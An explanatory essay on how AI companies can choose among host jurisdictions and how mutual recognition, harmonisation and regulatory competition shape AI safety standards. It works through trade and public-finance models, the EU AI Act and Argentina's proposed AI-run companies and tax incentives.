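# Jurisdiction shopping and mutual recognition in the governance of advanced AI

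## What are jurisdiction shopping and mutual recognition?

Jurisdiction shopping means choosing a legal home, a place of operation, a supervisor or an assessor for the rules that come with it. Mutual recognition means that countries accept each other's rules, or each other's assessments, as good enough for their own markets. Recognition makes shopping more attractive, because a lenient authority abroad is far more useful to a company if its approval also opens the markets of stricter countries. Lawyers and economists have argued about both for decades, mostly over company charters, investment funds and traded goods, and only recently over AI.

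### One company in four places

A hypothetical AI company called Tern registers on an island whose company law suits its founders. It trains its model in a desert state with cheap electricity and hires a laboratory in a mountain republic to test it. Most of its customers are in a large federation that includes none of these three places.

The island is Tern's legal seat, and its law governs the company's internal affairs, including what directors owe to shareholders, who can vote them out, and whether a promise about safety in the charter binds anyone. US states compete to be companies' legal seat, and Delaware is the best-known winner. This kind of company law barely regulates what the model does. The desert state, as the place of operation, controls what happens on its soil. Its permits for buildings, power and water apply to Tern's data centre, and so would any law it passed on training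 dangerous models.

An assessor in the republic, usually a private laboratory that Tern chooses and pays, checks one product at a time. A supervisor, by contrast, is a public authority with continuing power over the company. A company's legal seat often determines its supervisor, so a company that chooses where to register is often also choosing who will supervise it.

A market-access rule applies to anyone who sells in a country, wherever the seller is based. Tern can leave the island with some paperwork and can change laboratories between models, but it can avoid the federation's market-access rules only by giving up its customers there.

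The island and the desert state are host jurisdictions, places where an AI company or its computers have their legal base. The island is also a small jurisdiction, meaning that its own market is small compared with the business its hosted firms do elsewhere. A country can be small in this sense even if it is rich, well run or large in area.

Hosts have good reasons to want Tern, including fees, tax revenue and jobs. If they compete for it by lowering the protection their rules give, the result is a race to the bottom. They can also compete by raising that protection, in a race to the top, because a company that hopes to sell to hospitals or banks may want a host known for strictness. In *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, a March 2026 article for United Nations University, Tshilidzi Marwala feared a race to the bottom in which developers who find one country's safety audits too burdensome might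 move their work to a country with fewer restrictions. This is a forecast, and the article names no company that has done it.

### Who checks, and who checks the checkers

Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows whether a product or system meets legal or technical requirements. For ordinary goods it consists of testing, inspection and certification before the product goes on sale, according to EUR-Lex's *Mutual recognition agreements*, an official summary of EU law. The assessors may be government agencies, trade associations or private companies. A notified body is an organisation that an EU member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments under EU law.

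An assessor that depends on its customers' fees is tempted to be lenient with them. The usual safeguard is accreditation, the formal confirmation that an assessor is competent. *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation* (Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans, 2016) describes how the EU organises it. Certification bodies may compete for business across the EU, but the bodies that accredit them may not compete with each other. Each member state has only one accreditation body, which is non-profit and is reviewed by its counterparts in other states. Because every certification body has to reach the same high level of competence, Correia de Brito and colleagues see no race to the bottom among them.

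Accreditation seems to be a good check on a laboratory's competence, but a weaker one on its strictness. An accreditor can confirm that a laboratory has the right instruments and follows the right procedure, but will find it harder to notice that the laboratory settles every doubtful result in a good customer's favor.

### Accepting another country's rules

Mutual recognition of rules goes back to a dispute over a French blackcurrant liqueur. In September 1976 Rewe-Zentral, an importer in Cologne, asked the German spirits monopoly for permission to import Cassis de Dijon. The monopoly replied that Rewe needed no import permit but could not sell the drink in Germany. German rules required fruit liqueurs to contain at least 25% alcohol, and cassis contained 15 to 20%. Rewe sued, and a German court referred the dispute to the European Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

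In *Rewe-Zentral AG v Bundesmonopolverwaltung für Branntwein* (1979), known as Cassis de Dijon, the Court of Justice held that Germany had no valid reason to keep out a drink lawfully made and sold in another member state. Where no common European rule existed, an importing country could still enforce its own if it needed to for purposes such as public health, consumer protection, fair trading or the supervision of taxes.

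Germany tried to use that leeway by arguing that weak drinks build up a tolerance for alcohol more easily than strong ones do. The judges observed that German shops already sold a very wide range of weak drinks, and that people mostly dilute the strong ones. The government also argued that tax makes alcohol the most expensive ingredient, so the maker of a weaker liqueur gains an unfair advantage. The judges answered that a label showing origin and strength would give buyers the information they needed.

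The German government's broader objection was an early and very clear statement of the race to the bottom. If French law decided how weak a liqueur in a German shop could be, it wrote, Germany would have to relax the limit for its own producers too, and eventually "the rules of the least exigent Member State would be authoritative" everywhere. One state would then be able to legislate for the whole Community without the others even knowing. The Court never answered this argument directly. Its protection against such a race lies in the grounds on which a country can refuse a product, so much depends on how readily a country can use them.

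The European Commission allows exceptions to mutual recognition for public safety, health and the environment, but an authority that refuses a product must give detailed reasons, cite its technical or scientific evidence and show that the refusal is proportionate. The legal definition of "lawfully marketed", reproduced in the EU Agency for Railways' *Lawfully marketed in another Member State*, covers both goods that comply with the home state's rules and goods for which the home state has no rules. A product that has met no standard at home can therefore qualify for mutual recognition just as one that has met a strict standard can.

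Few countries have accepted this bargain. As of 2016, Correia de Brito and colleagues knew of two cases for goods, the EU itself and the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand. The Australasian arrangement is bolder in one respect, because the two governments mostly assume that their rules serve equivalent aims, while the EU has courts and common legislation to settle whether they do. It also covers occupations, and there Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, reported a problem it called "shopping and hopping", in which people register where the requirements are lightest and then move. The Commission still judged that the scheme worked well in general. Australia and New Zealand are also unusually similar in law, income and history.

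### Accepting only another country's tests

A much more common arrangement, the mutual recognition agreement, leaves every country's rules as they are. A laboratory in the exporting country tests a product against the importing country's requirements, and the importing country accepts the certificate without testing again. The two arrangements have similar names, and the European Commission warns readers not to confuse them. Correia de Brito and colleagues counted more than 130 mutual recognition agreements in 2016, most often for telecoms equipment, electronics and the manufacture of medicines.

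An invented example shows the difference between the two arrangements. Suppose the federation bans any model that gives usable help with more than 1 in 1,000 test requests for a cyberattack, while the republic allows up to 1 in 100. Tern's model gives such help with 1 in 300. If the federation recognises the republic's rules, the model goes on sale in the federation without anyone making a mistake or breaking a law. If the federation recognises only the republic's assessments, the laboratory has to apply the federation's limit, and an honest laboratory fails the model.

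Recognizing another country's rules exposes the federation to a lower standard, even when everyone abroad is diligent. If it recognizes assessments, the risk is a laboratory that is careless or anxious to keep Tern's business. The federation can retest a few models itself and refuse further certificates from the laboratory if it got them wrong. But if a foreign rule is simply weaker than its own, the federation can only invoke an exception or withdraw from the arrangement.

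World trade law also distinguishes between foreign rules and foreign test results. The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* requires governments to give "positive consideration" to accepting foreign rules as equivalent to their own. The duty is stricter for test results, which governments must accept whenever possible, provided they are satisfied that the foreign procedure gives the same assurance as theirs. They may ask for proof that the foreign assessor is competent, such as accreditation, and may still make reasonable spot checks.

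Even this limited form of mutual recognition has been hard to achieve. The United States and the EU signed an agreement in 1998 that covered six sectors. Correia de Brito and colleagues found that by 2016 it worked in two of them and applied to about a fifth of the trade its negotiators had expected. It did not work at all in medicines, medical devices or electrical goods.

### Equivalence, passports and harmonisation

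Equivalence is one country's decision that another's rules achieve the same result as its own. Mutual recognition of rules is similar, but it makes acceptance the norm and requires a justification for any refusal. With equivalence, the importing country is free to decide, and may do so product by product. Tern cannot rely on the republic's rules to sell in the federation until the federation has found them equivalent, and a later government can reverse that decision.

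A passport is the right to sell in every participating country with one authorisation from the home authority. An investment fund licensed in one EU member state, for example, can use a passport to reach investors in the others. Passports tend to rest on common rules. If the federation and the republic had agreed on a passport and a shared limit of 1 in 500, Tern could no longer shop for a looser limit, but it could shop for the authority that interprets the limit most generously.

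Harmonisation means that all the countries adopt one rule. This removes both the reason to shop for a better rule and the need to recognise another country's, but it does not settle whose tests count. In the EU's system for machinery, toys and similar goods, for example, legislation sets common safety objectives, voluntary European standards supply most of the technical detail, and a notified body must certify some riskier products. Unlike recognition, harmonisation requires countries to agree on the rule. In 1979 there was no European rule on the strength of liqueurs because the member states had not yet approved the Commission's proposal for one, which is why the question came before the judges.

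### The EU AI Act and the question of harm

The most important market-access rule for AI so far is the European Union's *EU AI Act* (2024). Under *Article 2*, the Act applies to anyone who places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. If Tern's federation were the EU, neither the island nor the desert state would offer a way around the Act. Training a model does not by itself trigger the Act, which excludes development and testing before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. The Act treats high-risk AI systems and general-purpose models separately. A high-risk AI system is one in a use, such as hiring or medical devices, for which the Act sets its main product requirements, and "conformity assessment" in the Act means assessment against those requirements. Separate duties apply to general-purpose models,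 which can perform a wide range of tasks and go into many different products. These include frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026. The high-risk rules will follow in December 2027 for stand-alone systems and in August 2028 for systems inside regulated products. The EU postponed the high-risk rules to these dates through an amending law, which has been in force since 27 July 2026 according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

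In the liqueur case, the judges could accept a label as enough protection because the person who read it was also the person who drank the liqueur. Many of the harms that people fear from AI would fall on people who don't use the product. If Tern's model helps a stranger break into a hospital's computers, the patients never bought the model or voted in the republic, and no label would have helped them. Economists call this an externality, meaning harm to people who had no part in choosing the product or the rules. A small jurisdiction can overlook such harm with little consequence to itself, because it collects the fees while most of the possible victims live abroad. The republic may still be conscientious, but if the authority Tern has chosen is lax, the harm is likely to fall mostly on foreigners.

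## When does competition between jurisdictions raise standards, and when does it lower them?

The optimistic theory of competition between governments starts from a case in which no government's rules harm its neighbours. The economists Richard Musgrave and Paul Samuelson had shown that no market sets the right level of spending on public goods such as defence, because people who will enjoy the goods anyway have reason to understate what they would pay. Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, replied that towns are different, because a family leaving the city can compare their schools, beaches, police and taxes. By choosing a town, the family reveals what it wants and agrees to pay for it. Tiebout also argued that town officials who let costs run above those of similar towns would soon lose their jobs.

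The argument assumes that people can move freely, know how towns differ, have many towns to choose from and need not live near work (Tiebout supposes that they live on dividends). It also assumes that each town has an ideal size, set by something like the length of its beach, and grows or shrinks towards that size, and that no town's services help or harm people in another.

*Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory* draws on a survey of over 500 households to argue that not every household may have to be well informed, because a well-informed minority of movers may put enough pressure on towns to benefit everyone. But in *A Critique of Tiebout's Theory of Local Public Expenditures*, Bewley (1981) could prove Tiebout's result rigorously only with assumptions that make public goods essentially private. Without those assumptions, towns may never settle into a stable pattern,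 or may settle into a wasteful one.

Tiebout knew that his assumption that towns don't affect their neighbours was false. A town gains if the next one sprays its trees against Dutch elm disease, and suffers if the next one neglects law enforcement. Where such effects are large, he thought towns might need to integrate some services, and he gave the state police and the FBI as examples.

Tern, the hypothetical AI company from the previous section, fits the assumptions about mobility and knowledge better than any family does, since it has lawyers to compare jurisdictions. But a family that chooses a town with bad policing bears the risk of burglary itself, while the effects of Tern's choosing the island's rules fall on people elsewhere.

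### Governments as stopgaps

Sinn (2002), in *The New Systems Competition*, objects to treating governments like competing firms. Governments mostly take on tasks at which private markets fail. If they then have to compete for mobile firms and money, those tasks are again subject to a market, and the original failure is likely to recur in the competition between governments. Sinn calls this the Selection Principle.

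Banking is his best example. A bank's creditors can't see how much risk it takes, and its owners can't lose more than they put in. Suppose a bank's owners put in 5 and its creditors lend it 95 without interest. The bank can make a safe loan that repays 104, or a risky one that is equally likely to repay 130 or 60. The safe loan leaves the owners with 9. The risky loan leaves them with either 35 or nothing, an average of 17.5, so they prefer it even though it repays only 95 on average. The creditors would get back all 95 with the safe loan, but an average of only 77.5 with the risky one.

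Creditors who see banks fail will charge higher interest, so banks as a group pay for their own recklessness and have reason to want a strict supervisor. Sinn argues that this incentive fails when many creditors are foreign and can't judge how strict each country's supervisor is. In the invented case, a supervisor who permits the risky loan adds 8.5 to the owners' expected profit and takes 17.5 from the creditors. The supervisor's country loses 9 if all the owners and creditors live there, but it gains once slightly more than half of the money lent to the bank comes from abroad.

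Sinn offers thin evidence that supervisors have behaved like this, mainly citing economists who blamed lax bank regulation for the Asian crisis of 1997 and 1998. He has much stronger evidence that money moves in response to taxes. In the autumn of 1987 the German government announced a 10% tax on interest, collected at source. Germany had taken in DM 3 billion of long-term capital in the year before the announcement, and DM 95 billion left in the year after it. The government repealed the tax four months after introducing it. Data centres, however, are harder to move than bank balances.

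Sinn accepts the usual objection to his argument, that competition forces badly run governments to improve, but doubts that this helps the world as a whole. Competition between factories also drives out managers who pay to avoid pollution, leaving the polluters in business. Governments under pressure will copy whatever works for their neighbours, even if it works at other countries' expense. Sinn doesn't conclude that a central authority should always take over, since it might do an even worse job.

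The Selection Principle is only a presumption, because governments also regulate out of habit or to protect a favoured industry. Competition that weakens such rules probably does good. American lawyers have had much the same argument about company charters, in which William Cary saw a race to the bottom and Ralph Winter saw something closer to a race to the top.

### Dirty products and clean ones

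Mutual recognition can start a race to the bottom even if no company moves. *A Comparative Institutional Analysis of Agreements on Product Standards* (Costinot, 2008) models two identical countries, each with one firm that sells in both. Each firm can make a clean product or a cheaper, dirty one that pollutes wherever people use it. Buyers ignore the pollution because each purchase adds so little to it. Each government cares only about its own consumers and its own firm's profits in both countries.

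The governments can't write a treaty that covers every product in advance, so they must pick one blanket rule. Under national treatment, a basic WTO principle, each government sets one standard for everything sold on its territory, whoever made it. Under mutual recognition, each government sets the standard for its own firm, wherever that firm sells.

Suppose the keenest buyer would pay $100 for the product, and the clean version costs $20 more to make. By Costinot's equations, the two countries together do best to require the clean version once each dirty unit does more than $24 of harm. Under national treatment, both governments require it too early, at $18, because they ignore the profits that the foreign firm loses. Under mutual recognition, they wait until the harm reaches about $54, because a clean standard would handicap their own firm in the export market and because they ignore the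 half of the pollution from that firm's products that falls abroad. If each unit does $40 of harm, both governments allow the dirty version under mutual recognition, although both countries would be better off if neither did.

Costinot concludes that mutual recognition tends to suit goods that do little harm to others, while national treatment tends to suit goods that do a lot. Mutual recognition is still better than having no standards, because without standards firms would always sell the dirty version, whereas governments under mutual recognition do eventually act.

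The finding that national treatment makes standards too strict is fairly robust to changes in the assumptions of Costinot's model. The race to the bottom depends more on those assumptions, because it requires governments to be willing to sacrifice their own consumers for their firms' profits. Governments are always willing to do so in the model, but might not be if firms competed in some other way. Costinot adds that the race to the bottom returns under any market structure if politicians give enough weight to companies' profits, which is plausible for AI.

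Costinot also thinks the results would hold if buyers couldn't tell the clean version from the dirty one. Labels would help, but people find it hard to take in the information on them. A liqueur's label can give its strength as a single number, but nobody has an equally simple number for how dangerous an AI model is.

The model probably understates the drawbacks of mutual recognition for AI because it assumes that countries are identical. When Costinot lets one country be poorer and care less about the standard, mutual recognition becomes less favorable to the richer one. The terms are even more unequal when the partner is a small jurisdiction. Harm that spreads back across borders would restrain such a host somewhat, because a government that sets one standard for all of its firm's sales has to consider the share of the harm that returns, but for a very small host that share is tiny.

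### Where recognition works perfectly

Grossman, McCalman and Staiger (2021), in *The “New” Economics of Trade Agreements*, make the best theoretical case for mutual recognition and show its limits. Their model has many firms that can enter and leave the market freely, and two countries whose consumers have different preferences. A firm can sell a different version of its product in each country, but pays more the more the versions differ. Shipping is costly, so firms sell relatively more at home.

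Suppose first that a product affects only the person who buys it. Without regulation, firms choose the designs that are best for the two countries together. But each government can gain by imposing awkward standards on imports. Foreign firms then close, new firms open at home, and consumers there can buy more goods that have no shipping cost. National treatment doesn't solve this, because no government has a reason to offer a standard that suits foreign firms.

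Mutual recognition does solve this problem, provided that each government can set at least two standards. A government will choose one standard that suits its firms' home sales and another that suits their exports. The firms would have picked these designs anyway, the other country has to accept them, and the outcome is as good as it can be. The EU's requirement that a product be "lawfully marketed" at home could interfere with this, since a firm might have to sell a little of its export version at home to qualify.

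The result fails once a product affects people other than its buyer. Suppose both governments have set the best possible standards. Mutual recognition lets a firm meet any of them, so it picks the most profitable one, whether or not that standard was meant for it. Each government is also tempted to shift its export standard slightly towards what its firms would like, because new firms then open on its territory while foreign consumers bear all of the extra harm. Grossman and colleagues reach this conclusion even though the harm in their model stays in the country where people use the product. They leave out harm that crosses borders because it obviously calls for cooperation.

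They advise negotiating standards directly for goods with serious externalities and relying on mutual recognition for the rest, with exceptions where a country can prove harm. For AI, a government might accept a foreign standard for how accurately a system transcribes dictation but insist on a common limit for how much help a frontier model gives with a cyberattack. The same company, and even the same model, could fall under both arrangements.

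### A host's sums

Neither trade model includes a host that depends on fees for income, or companies that choose among hosts. In an invented example with both, a host jurisdiction earns a fee of 1 from each AI company. Strict rules attract 10 companies that each cause harm of 1, while lax rules attract 40 that each cause harm of 5. The host bears a share *s* of the total harm, and foreigners bear the rest.

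The host therefore earns 10 − 10*s* if it is strict and 40 − 200*s* if it is lax. Under lax rules, it collects 30 more in fees but bears 190*s* more in harm, so it gains from being lax whenever *s* is below 30/190, or about 0.16. If foreign markets admit only companies from strict hosts, so that lax rules attract just 2 companies, a lax host earns 2 − 10*s*.

| Host's share of the harm | Strict rules | Lax rules, foreign markets open | Lax rules, foreign markets closed to lax hosts |
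|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (small jurisdiction) | 9.9 | 38 | 1.9 |
| 0.4 (large country) | 6 | −40 | −2 |

A large country that bears 40% of the harm has a strong reason to be strict. A small jurisdiction that bears 1% chooses lax rules if it can, even though total harm rises from 10 to 200, because it bears only 2 of the 200. Its government doesn't have to be corrupt or incompetent to do this. Once foreign markets close to jurisdictions with lax rules, the same government chooses strict rules, though it is still indifferent to harm abroad, because its payoff is now 9.9 with strict rules and 1.9 with lax ones.

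Unconditional mutual recognition reverses that. If foreign markets must accept any company its home authority has approved, the 40 companies come back and the small host is lax again.

The market-access rule also doesn't have to be enforced perfectly. At a share of 0.01, a host benefits from lax rules only if they attract at least 11 companies. Foreign markets could therefore admit several companies from a lax host and still persuade it to tighten its rules.

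The example leaves out reputation, liability and repeated dealings. A disaster could damage a host's reputation and push it towards stricter rules, though perhaps only after the disaster. If victims could sue the companies, lax rules would save the companies less and attract fewer of them. However, liability can't reach beyond what a company owns, which is the same limit the bank owners exploited. A large market can punish a host next year for what it does now, and hosts that meet every year can agree to stop undercutting each other.

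The example's most serious omission is the benefit of AI. A small host ignores foreigners' gains as well as their losses. If each company brought the world benefits worth more than about 6.3, and the companies deterred by strict rules would not operate anywhere else, then 40 lax companies would be better for the world than 10 strict ones. So the example can't establish whether strict rules are good, only how far a host's choice can differ from everyone else's interests.

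### Comply, evade or leave

In the discussion so far, companies have only chosen a host jurisdiction. In *AI regulation* (2025), Filippo Lancieri, Laura Edelson and Stefan Bechtold treat them as players who respond to each government's moves. A government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, a company decides whether to comply or evade. If the company evades, the government decides whether to tolerate the evasion or step up enforcement, for instance by applying its law to conduct abroad. Finally, the company can withdraw from the market.

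Tern's choice depends on whether it expects the federation to enforce the law, as some more invented numbers show. Tern's sales in the federation are worth 50, complying costs 20, and evading costs 5. If Tern evades and the federation steps up enforcement, Tern must also comply and pay a fine of 10, which leaves it with 15. Suppose enforcement costs the federation 8 and prevents harm of 15. The federation will enforce, and Tern, expecting this, complies at once and keeps 30. If enforcement costs the federation 20, it will tolerate evasion, so Tern evades and keeps 45. If compliance costs 60, more than the market is worth, Tern leaves as soon as enforcement becomes credible. The same law can therefore lead to compliance, evasion or exit, depending on costs that the law doesn't specify.

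Lancieri and colleagues give real cases of companies leaving a country over its rules, including Google and Meta, which withdrew from China over its censorship laws. Exit protects the country's rules and its citizens, but those citizens may lose access to the best technology. A company can therefore benefit from threatening to leave even if it doesn't intend to.

When several governments regulate AI, companies can play one against another. The paper's main concern here is regulatory capture, in which the rules come to serve the companies. According to the paper, technology companies captured the Irish privacy regulator and so blocked enforcement of the EU's data protection law, and the French AI company Mistral partly did the same with EU rules on AI.

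A company can capture its host without bribes by sharing what it saves under lax rules, through higher fees, a new data centre or well-paid jobs. In the calculation above, closing the foreign markets left a lax host with 2 companies and earnings of 1.9. The small host would go back to lax rules if each of the two paid more than 5 instead of 1. A company might be willing to pay that if it doesn't need the foreign markets and expects lax rules to save it months of testing. A market-access rule therefore works least well against the few companies with the most to gain from a lax host.

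If governments tolerate differences between national rules, companies will exploit them, but if every government insists on its own rules, companies must build a separate product for each market or abandon some markets. Lancieri and colleagues see four possible outcomes: a loose patchwork of national regimes, harmonisation, one large market whose rules spread abroad (the "Brussels effect"), and full fragmentation. They expect governments to guard their independence over matters such as computing infrastructure and training data, and to cooperate selectively elsewhere. They consider harmonisation risky too, because companies might get governments to settle on a level of regulation that suits the companies.

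President Trump's executive order of January 2025, which rescinded several AI safety measures, has been interpreted as an invitation for companies to move to the United States. American policy has since become harder to classify. Congress did not enact a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, and Fast Company Middle East has reported on US government restrictions on access to Anthropic's models.

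### Would light rules secure a lead?

A large country bears much of the harm that its own companies do, so if it weighs only the benefits of hosting them against that harm, it should be strict. The main argument for light rules in large countries also counts the value of being ahead in AI. At the Paris AI summit in 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030.

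A related argument is that strict rules send the work elsewhere. *Antitrust at a Crossroads*, from the trade association ACT, predicts that capital and talent will migrate if the United States copies the EU's approach. The FII Institute's *Politics Is Local, but AI Is Everywhere* (2026), an op-ed co-written by the lawyer Danny Tobey, compares heavy local regulation to squeezing a balloon, which then swells somewhere else. Tobey accepts that well-targeted rules can help innovation, and the op-ed acknowledges the think tank Bruegel's view that Europe's decline in research and development was decades in the making. That makes digital regulation a poor explanation for much of the decline.

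Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, gives the fullest reply to the argument that dropping safety rules would serve national security. Abiri accepts national security as the goal but rejects the three assumptions the argument depends on: that a lead in AI lasts, that regulation slows innovation, and that getting ahead without safeguards makes a country safer.

Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. The United States had no general AI statute then, so light federal rules did not preserve its lead. A defender of light rules could reply that the gap might have closed even faster under heavier ones. Even a short lead might be valuable if AI speeds up AI research, because the leader could use it to pull further ahead. Abiri's figure is therefore a stronger argument against counting on a permanent lead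 than against wanting a temporary one.

Abiri's evidence on innovation comes largely from studies of environmental rules. A 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato found that such rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology. This is useful evidence against the claim that regulation always cripples an industry, but it is less informative about a safety test that delays a new model for months while a rival releases one. Abiri also says that investment flows towards regulated markets, but rich countries tend to regulate more and attract investment for many reasons.

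How a rule is designed may matter more than how strict it is. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* models a company that makes a general AI system and a specialist company that builds a product on it, each deciding how much to invest in safety. A weak minimum standard can make the final product less safe than no standard would. Researchers describing a similar model in Fast Company Middle East explain that a weak rule for the specialist lets the general provider cut back its own safety work. Well-set requirements for both companies assure each that the other will contribute, and in some cases they made the product safer and better and both companies richer. A jurisdiction that competes by offering a weak safety rule could therefore do more damage than one with no rule.

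On security, Abiri argues that deregulation makes cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, spreads the ability to make biological weapons in the medium term, and in the long term would remove the tools for keeping very advanced AI under human control. Supporters of deregulation answer that a hostile government with the best AI is also a security risk, and that domestic safety rules do nothing to restrain it. In the host's sums, a large country that bears 40% of the harm earns 6 if it is strict and loses 40 if it is lax, so the lead would have to be worth more than 46 to justify lax rules. Nobody knows the real figures, so disagreements about the rules are often about how much a few months' lead is worth.

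Abiri makes two distinct claims. The first is that deregulation makes a country less safe even if its rivals keep their rules. If so, a government gains by staying strict whatever the others do, and no treaty is necessary. The second, which gives the article its title, is that all countries end up worse off when each deregulates to gain an advantage. This can be true even if each government would gain from being the only one to cut its rules, as in Costinot's model, where both governments allow the dirty product and both regret it. Abiri advises governments to refuse to compete in this way, but a government that would gain from cutting its rules alone would then be giving up an advantage to its rivals unless they refused too.

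## Which jurisdictions are bidding for AI firms, and have firms moved?

Argentina's government hopes to gain by having lighter AI rules than its rivals. "We are not going to regulate artificial intelligence," President Javier Milei told the US Chamber of Commerce in October 2026, according to ABC News' *Argentina's Milei pitches a regulation-free AI haven* (2026). His government has also sent Congress a bill that would let AI systems run companies and another that would cut taxes on very large technology projects. Neither was law by early December 2026.

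### Companies without employees

The companies bill, dated 29 May 2026, would replace a 1972 law and loosen company law. For example, founders could leave a company's purpose open, and shareholders could choose arbitration or foreign law for their disputes. The law firm Marval's summary, *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, also describes two new types of company. An automated company would operate through algorithms or AI agents and need no employees, but it would have to include the word "Automated" in its name. A decentralised autonomous operational company, or DAO, would follow programmed rules on a blockchain, and its members would hold digital tokens instead of shares.

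Milei calls such ventures non-human corporations, which is a little misleading. Human shareholders would be optional, but even the DAO, the most autonomous form, would need several people, according to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026). A human legal representative would have to sign whatever requires a person's signature. A human promoter would set the company up and have unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. A company subject to anti-money-laundering rules would also need a human compliance officer.

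The promoter's unlimited liability is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because it would end once the company is on the public register. The company then takes over the debts from its formation, and the promoter is free of them. People whom the company harms can claim against its assets, but they can pursue the human managers personally only for such things as deliberate wrongdoing, abuse of their powers or a breach of the law. If an AI-run company with assets of 10 does damage of 100, and no manager has done anything unlawful, the victims recover 10 and bear the other 90.

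Any limited company can leave its victims without full compensation in this way. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objects more specifically to removing a clearly accountable person from the company's decisions. After Milei compared the plan to the Dutch East India Company, Harari replied that the Dutch company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire, and warned that Buenos Aires might become a "new Batavia". Other critics add that the threat of prosecution, which restrains human executives, does little to deter an algorithm.

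Milei answered that a legal category would make AI-run businesses easier to regulate, because a regulator could deal with a named company instead of software operating out of sight. He has a point, since a registered company has a name, an address and perhaps some assets, which a stray AI agent lacks. But victims would gain little from suing a company that has no money. The bill would also bar public registries and enforcement authorities from issuing resolutions that restrict its provisions or add conditions to them, so the officials who deal most directly with these companies could do little if the new legal forms worked badly.

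Federico Sturzenegger, the minister behind the reform, told senators in June that there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe than others (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). No country has tried them at scale, so there is no track record to check his claim against.

A rival bill in Argentina's lower house, the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, would allow automated companies on stricter terms. Every automated company would need a permanent human representative living in Argentina who answers for the system's lawful operation. If the post stayed empty for more than 30 days, managers and shareholders who tolerated the vacancy would become personally liable for debts that arose during it. The company would have to keep records that let the authorities reconstruct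 its important automated decisions. Companies above a certain size or level of risk would also need insurance against harm to others.

Insurance covers the missing 90 in the example above, up to the policy's limit. It also gives the insurer a financial reason to ask how the AI works before anything goes wrong. The rival bill would still register low-risk companies within 24 working hours, so it evidently treats quick registration as compatible with having a responsible human.

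The government's bill has stalled. In August a Senate committee was still hearing from company lawyers, who disagreed about the bill's merits. Officials from the provinces of La Pampa and La Rioja objected that it would intrude on provincial powers, according to La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026). Milei then called Congress into extraordinary session for December, when it can debate only what the president puts on the agenda. The companies bill is not among the eleven items listed in Política Argentina's *Javier Milei oficializó la convocatoria a sesiones extraordinarias en el Congreso* (2026), or the two bills the government added later, described in Perfil's *Milei sumó a extraordinarias dos proyectos de aliados clave* (2026). Congress can't pass it this year unless Milei adds it.

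### A tax cut and a cold climate

The tax bill, known as Súper RIGI, has got further. It would cut corporate income tax from 25% to 15% for projects of at least $1 billion in AI and other new industries. The tax and currency benefits would last for 30 years, according to Bertolotti, in *Diputados aprobó el Súper RIGI*. The lower house passed the bill in June 2026. To win votes in the Senate, the government agreed that large data centres must have their own electrical substations and that projects must buy a minimum share from local suppliers, as M24Digital's *Super-RIGI* (2026) reported in September. If the Senate approves the amended text, the lower house must vote again, which it plans to do on 17 December, according to Balza (2026), in *Diputados sesionará dos veces a mediados de diciembre*.

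In FARN's *El Senado de remate* (2026), civil-society groups complain that Argentina's tax bill would shield projects for 30 years and neutralise state control, and that the companies bill would obscure who really owns a business. Argentina's history of economic crises explains why investors might want such a long guarantee. How serious the complaint about the tax bill is depends on what the shield covers. A fixed tax rate does little to AI safety by itself, but a guarantee against new regulation could do a lot of damage, since nobody knows what safety rules a data centre will need in 2050. The complaint about ownership is less convincing for DAOs, whose tokens could pass only between identified members.

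Argentina's main attraction may be Patagonia's land, climate and energy rather than the country's rules. The region has empty land, cold air to cool the machines, strong wind and one of the world's largest shale deposits. Green Capital, a Polish energy company, compared sites around the world for a $3 billion data centre and found Patagonia the best in every category, but it hasn't yet found a customer. Pampa Energía, a large Argentine power company, is looking for someone to build a data centre that it can supply with gas-fired electricity. In October 2025 OpenAI and a firm called Sur Energy signed a letter of intent for a Patagonian project worth up to $25 billion, but the letter doesn't oblige anyone to build.

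Visitor logs show that representatives of OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Oracle have met Argentina's President Milei or his aides in recent months. The visits are evidence of interest, but they don't show that any of these firms has relocated. ABC News notes that Argentina still trails its neighbours as a site for data centres.

Argentina would gain foreign investment and a new buyer for its energy, but few jobs, because data centres don't need many workers. The incentives don't require companies to reserve any computing capacity for Argentines or to disclose how much energy and water they use.

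Despite its size, Argentina may act like a small jurisdiction when it regulates frontier models, because it has only about 0.6% of the world's people. If the harm from a frontier model were spread evenly across the world's population, Argentina's share would be far below the 16% at which the host in the previous section's calculation stopped gaining from lax rules. Argentina would bear a much larger share of the harm from an automated company that cheated Argentine customers. The same incentives could therefore lead a government to be careful about local fraud but lax about frontier models.

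### Islands that sell a good name

Small jurisdictions that already depend on foreign business can't provide much land or power, and many already charge companies little or no tax. Instead, they mostly offer a legal form or a supervisor that customers elsewhere trust.

The Isle of Man's government has planned a National Office for AI Development and Regulation. The island already licenses online gambling companies whose customers are nearly all abroad. Those companies could find cheaper licences elsewhere, but a licence from a respected regulator helps them deal with banks. The new office could give AI companies the same credibility. The difficulty is that, as the office's name suggests, the officials who attract AI companies to the island would belong to the same body as those who discipline them.

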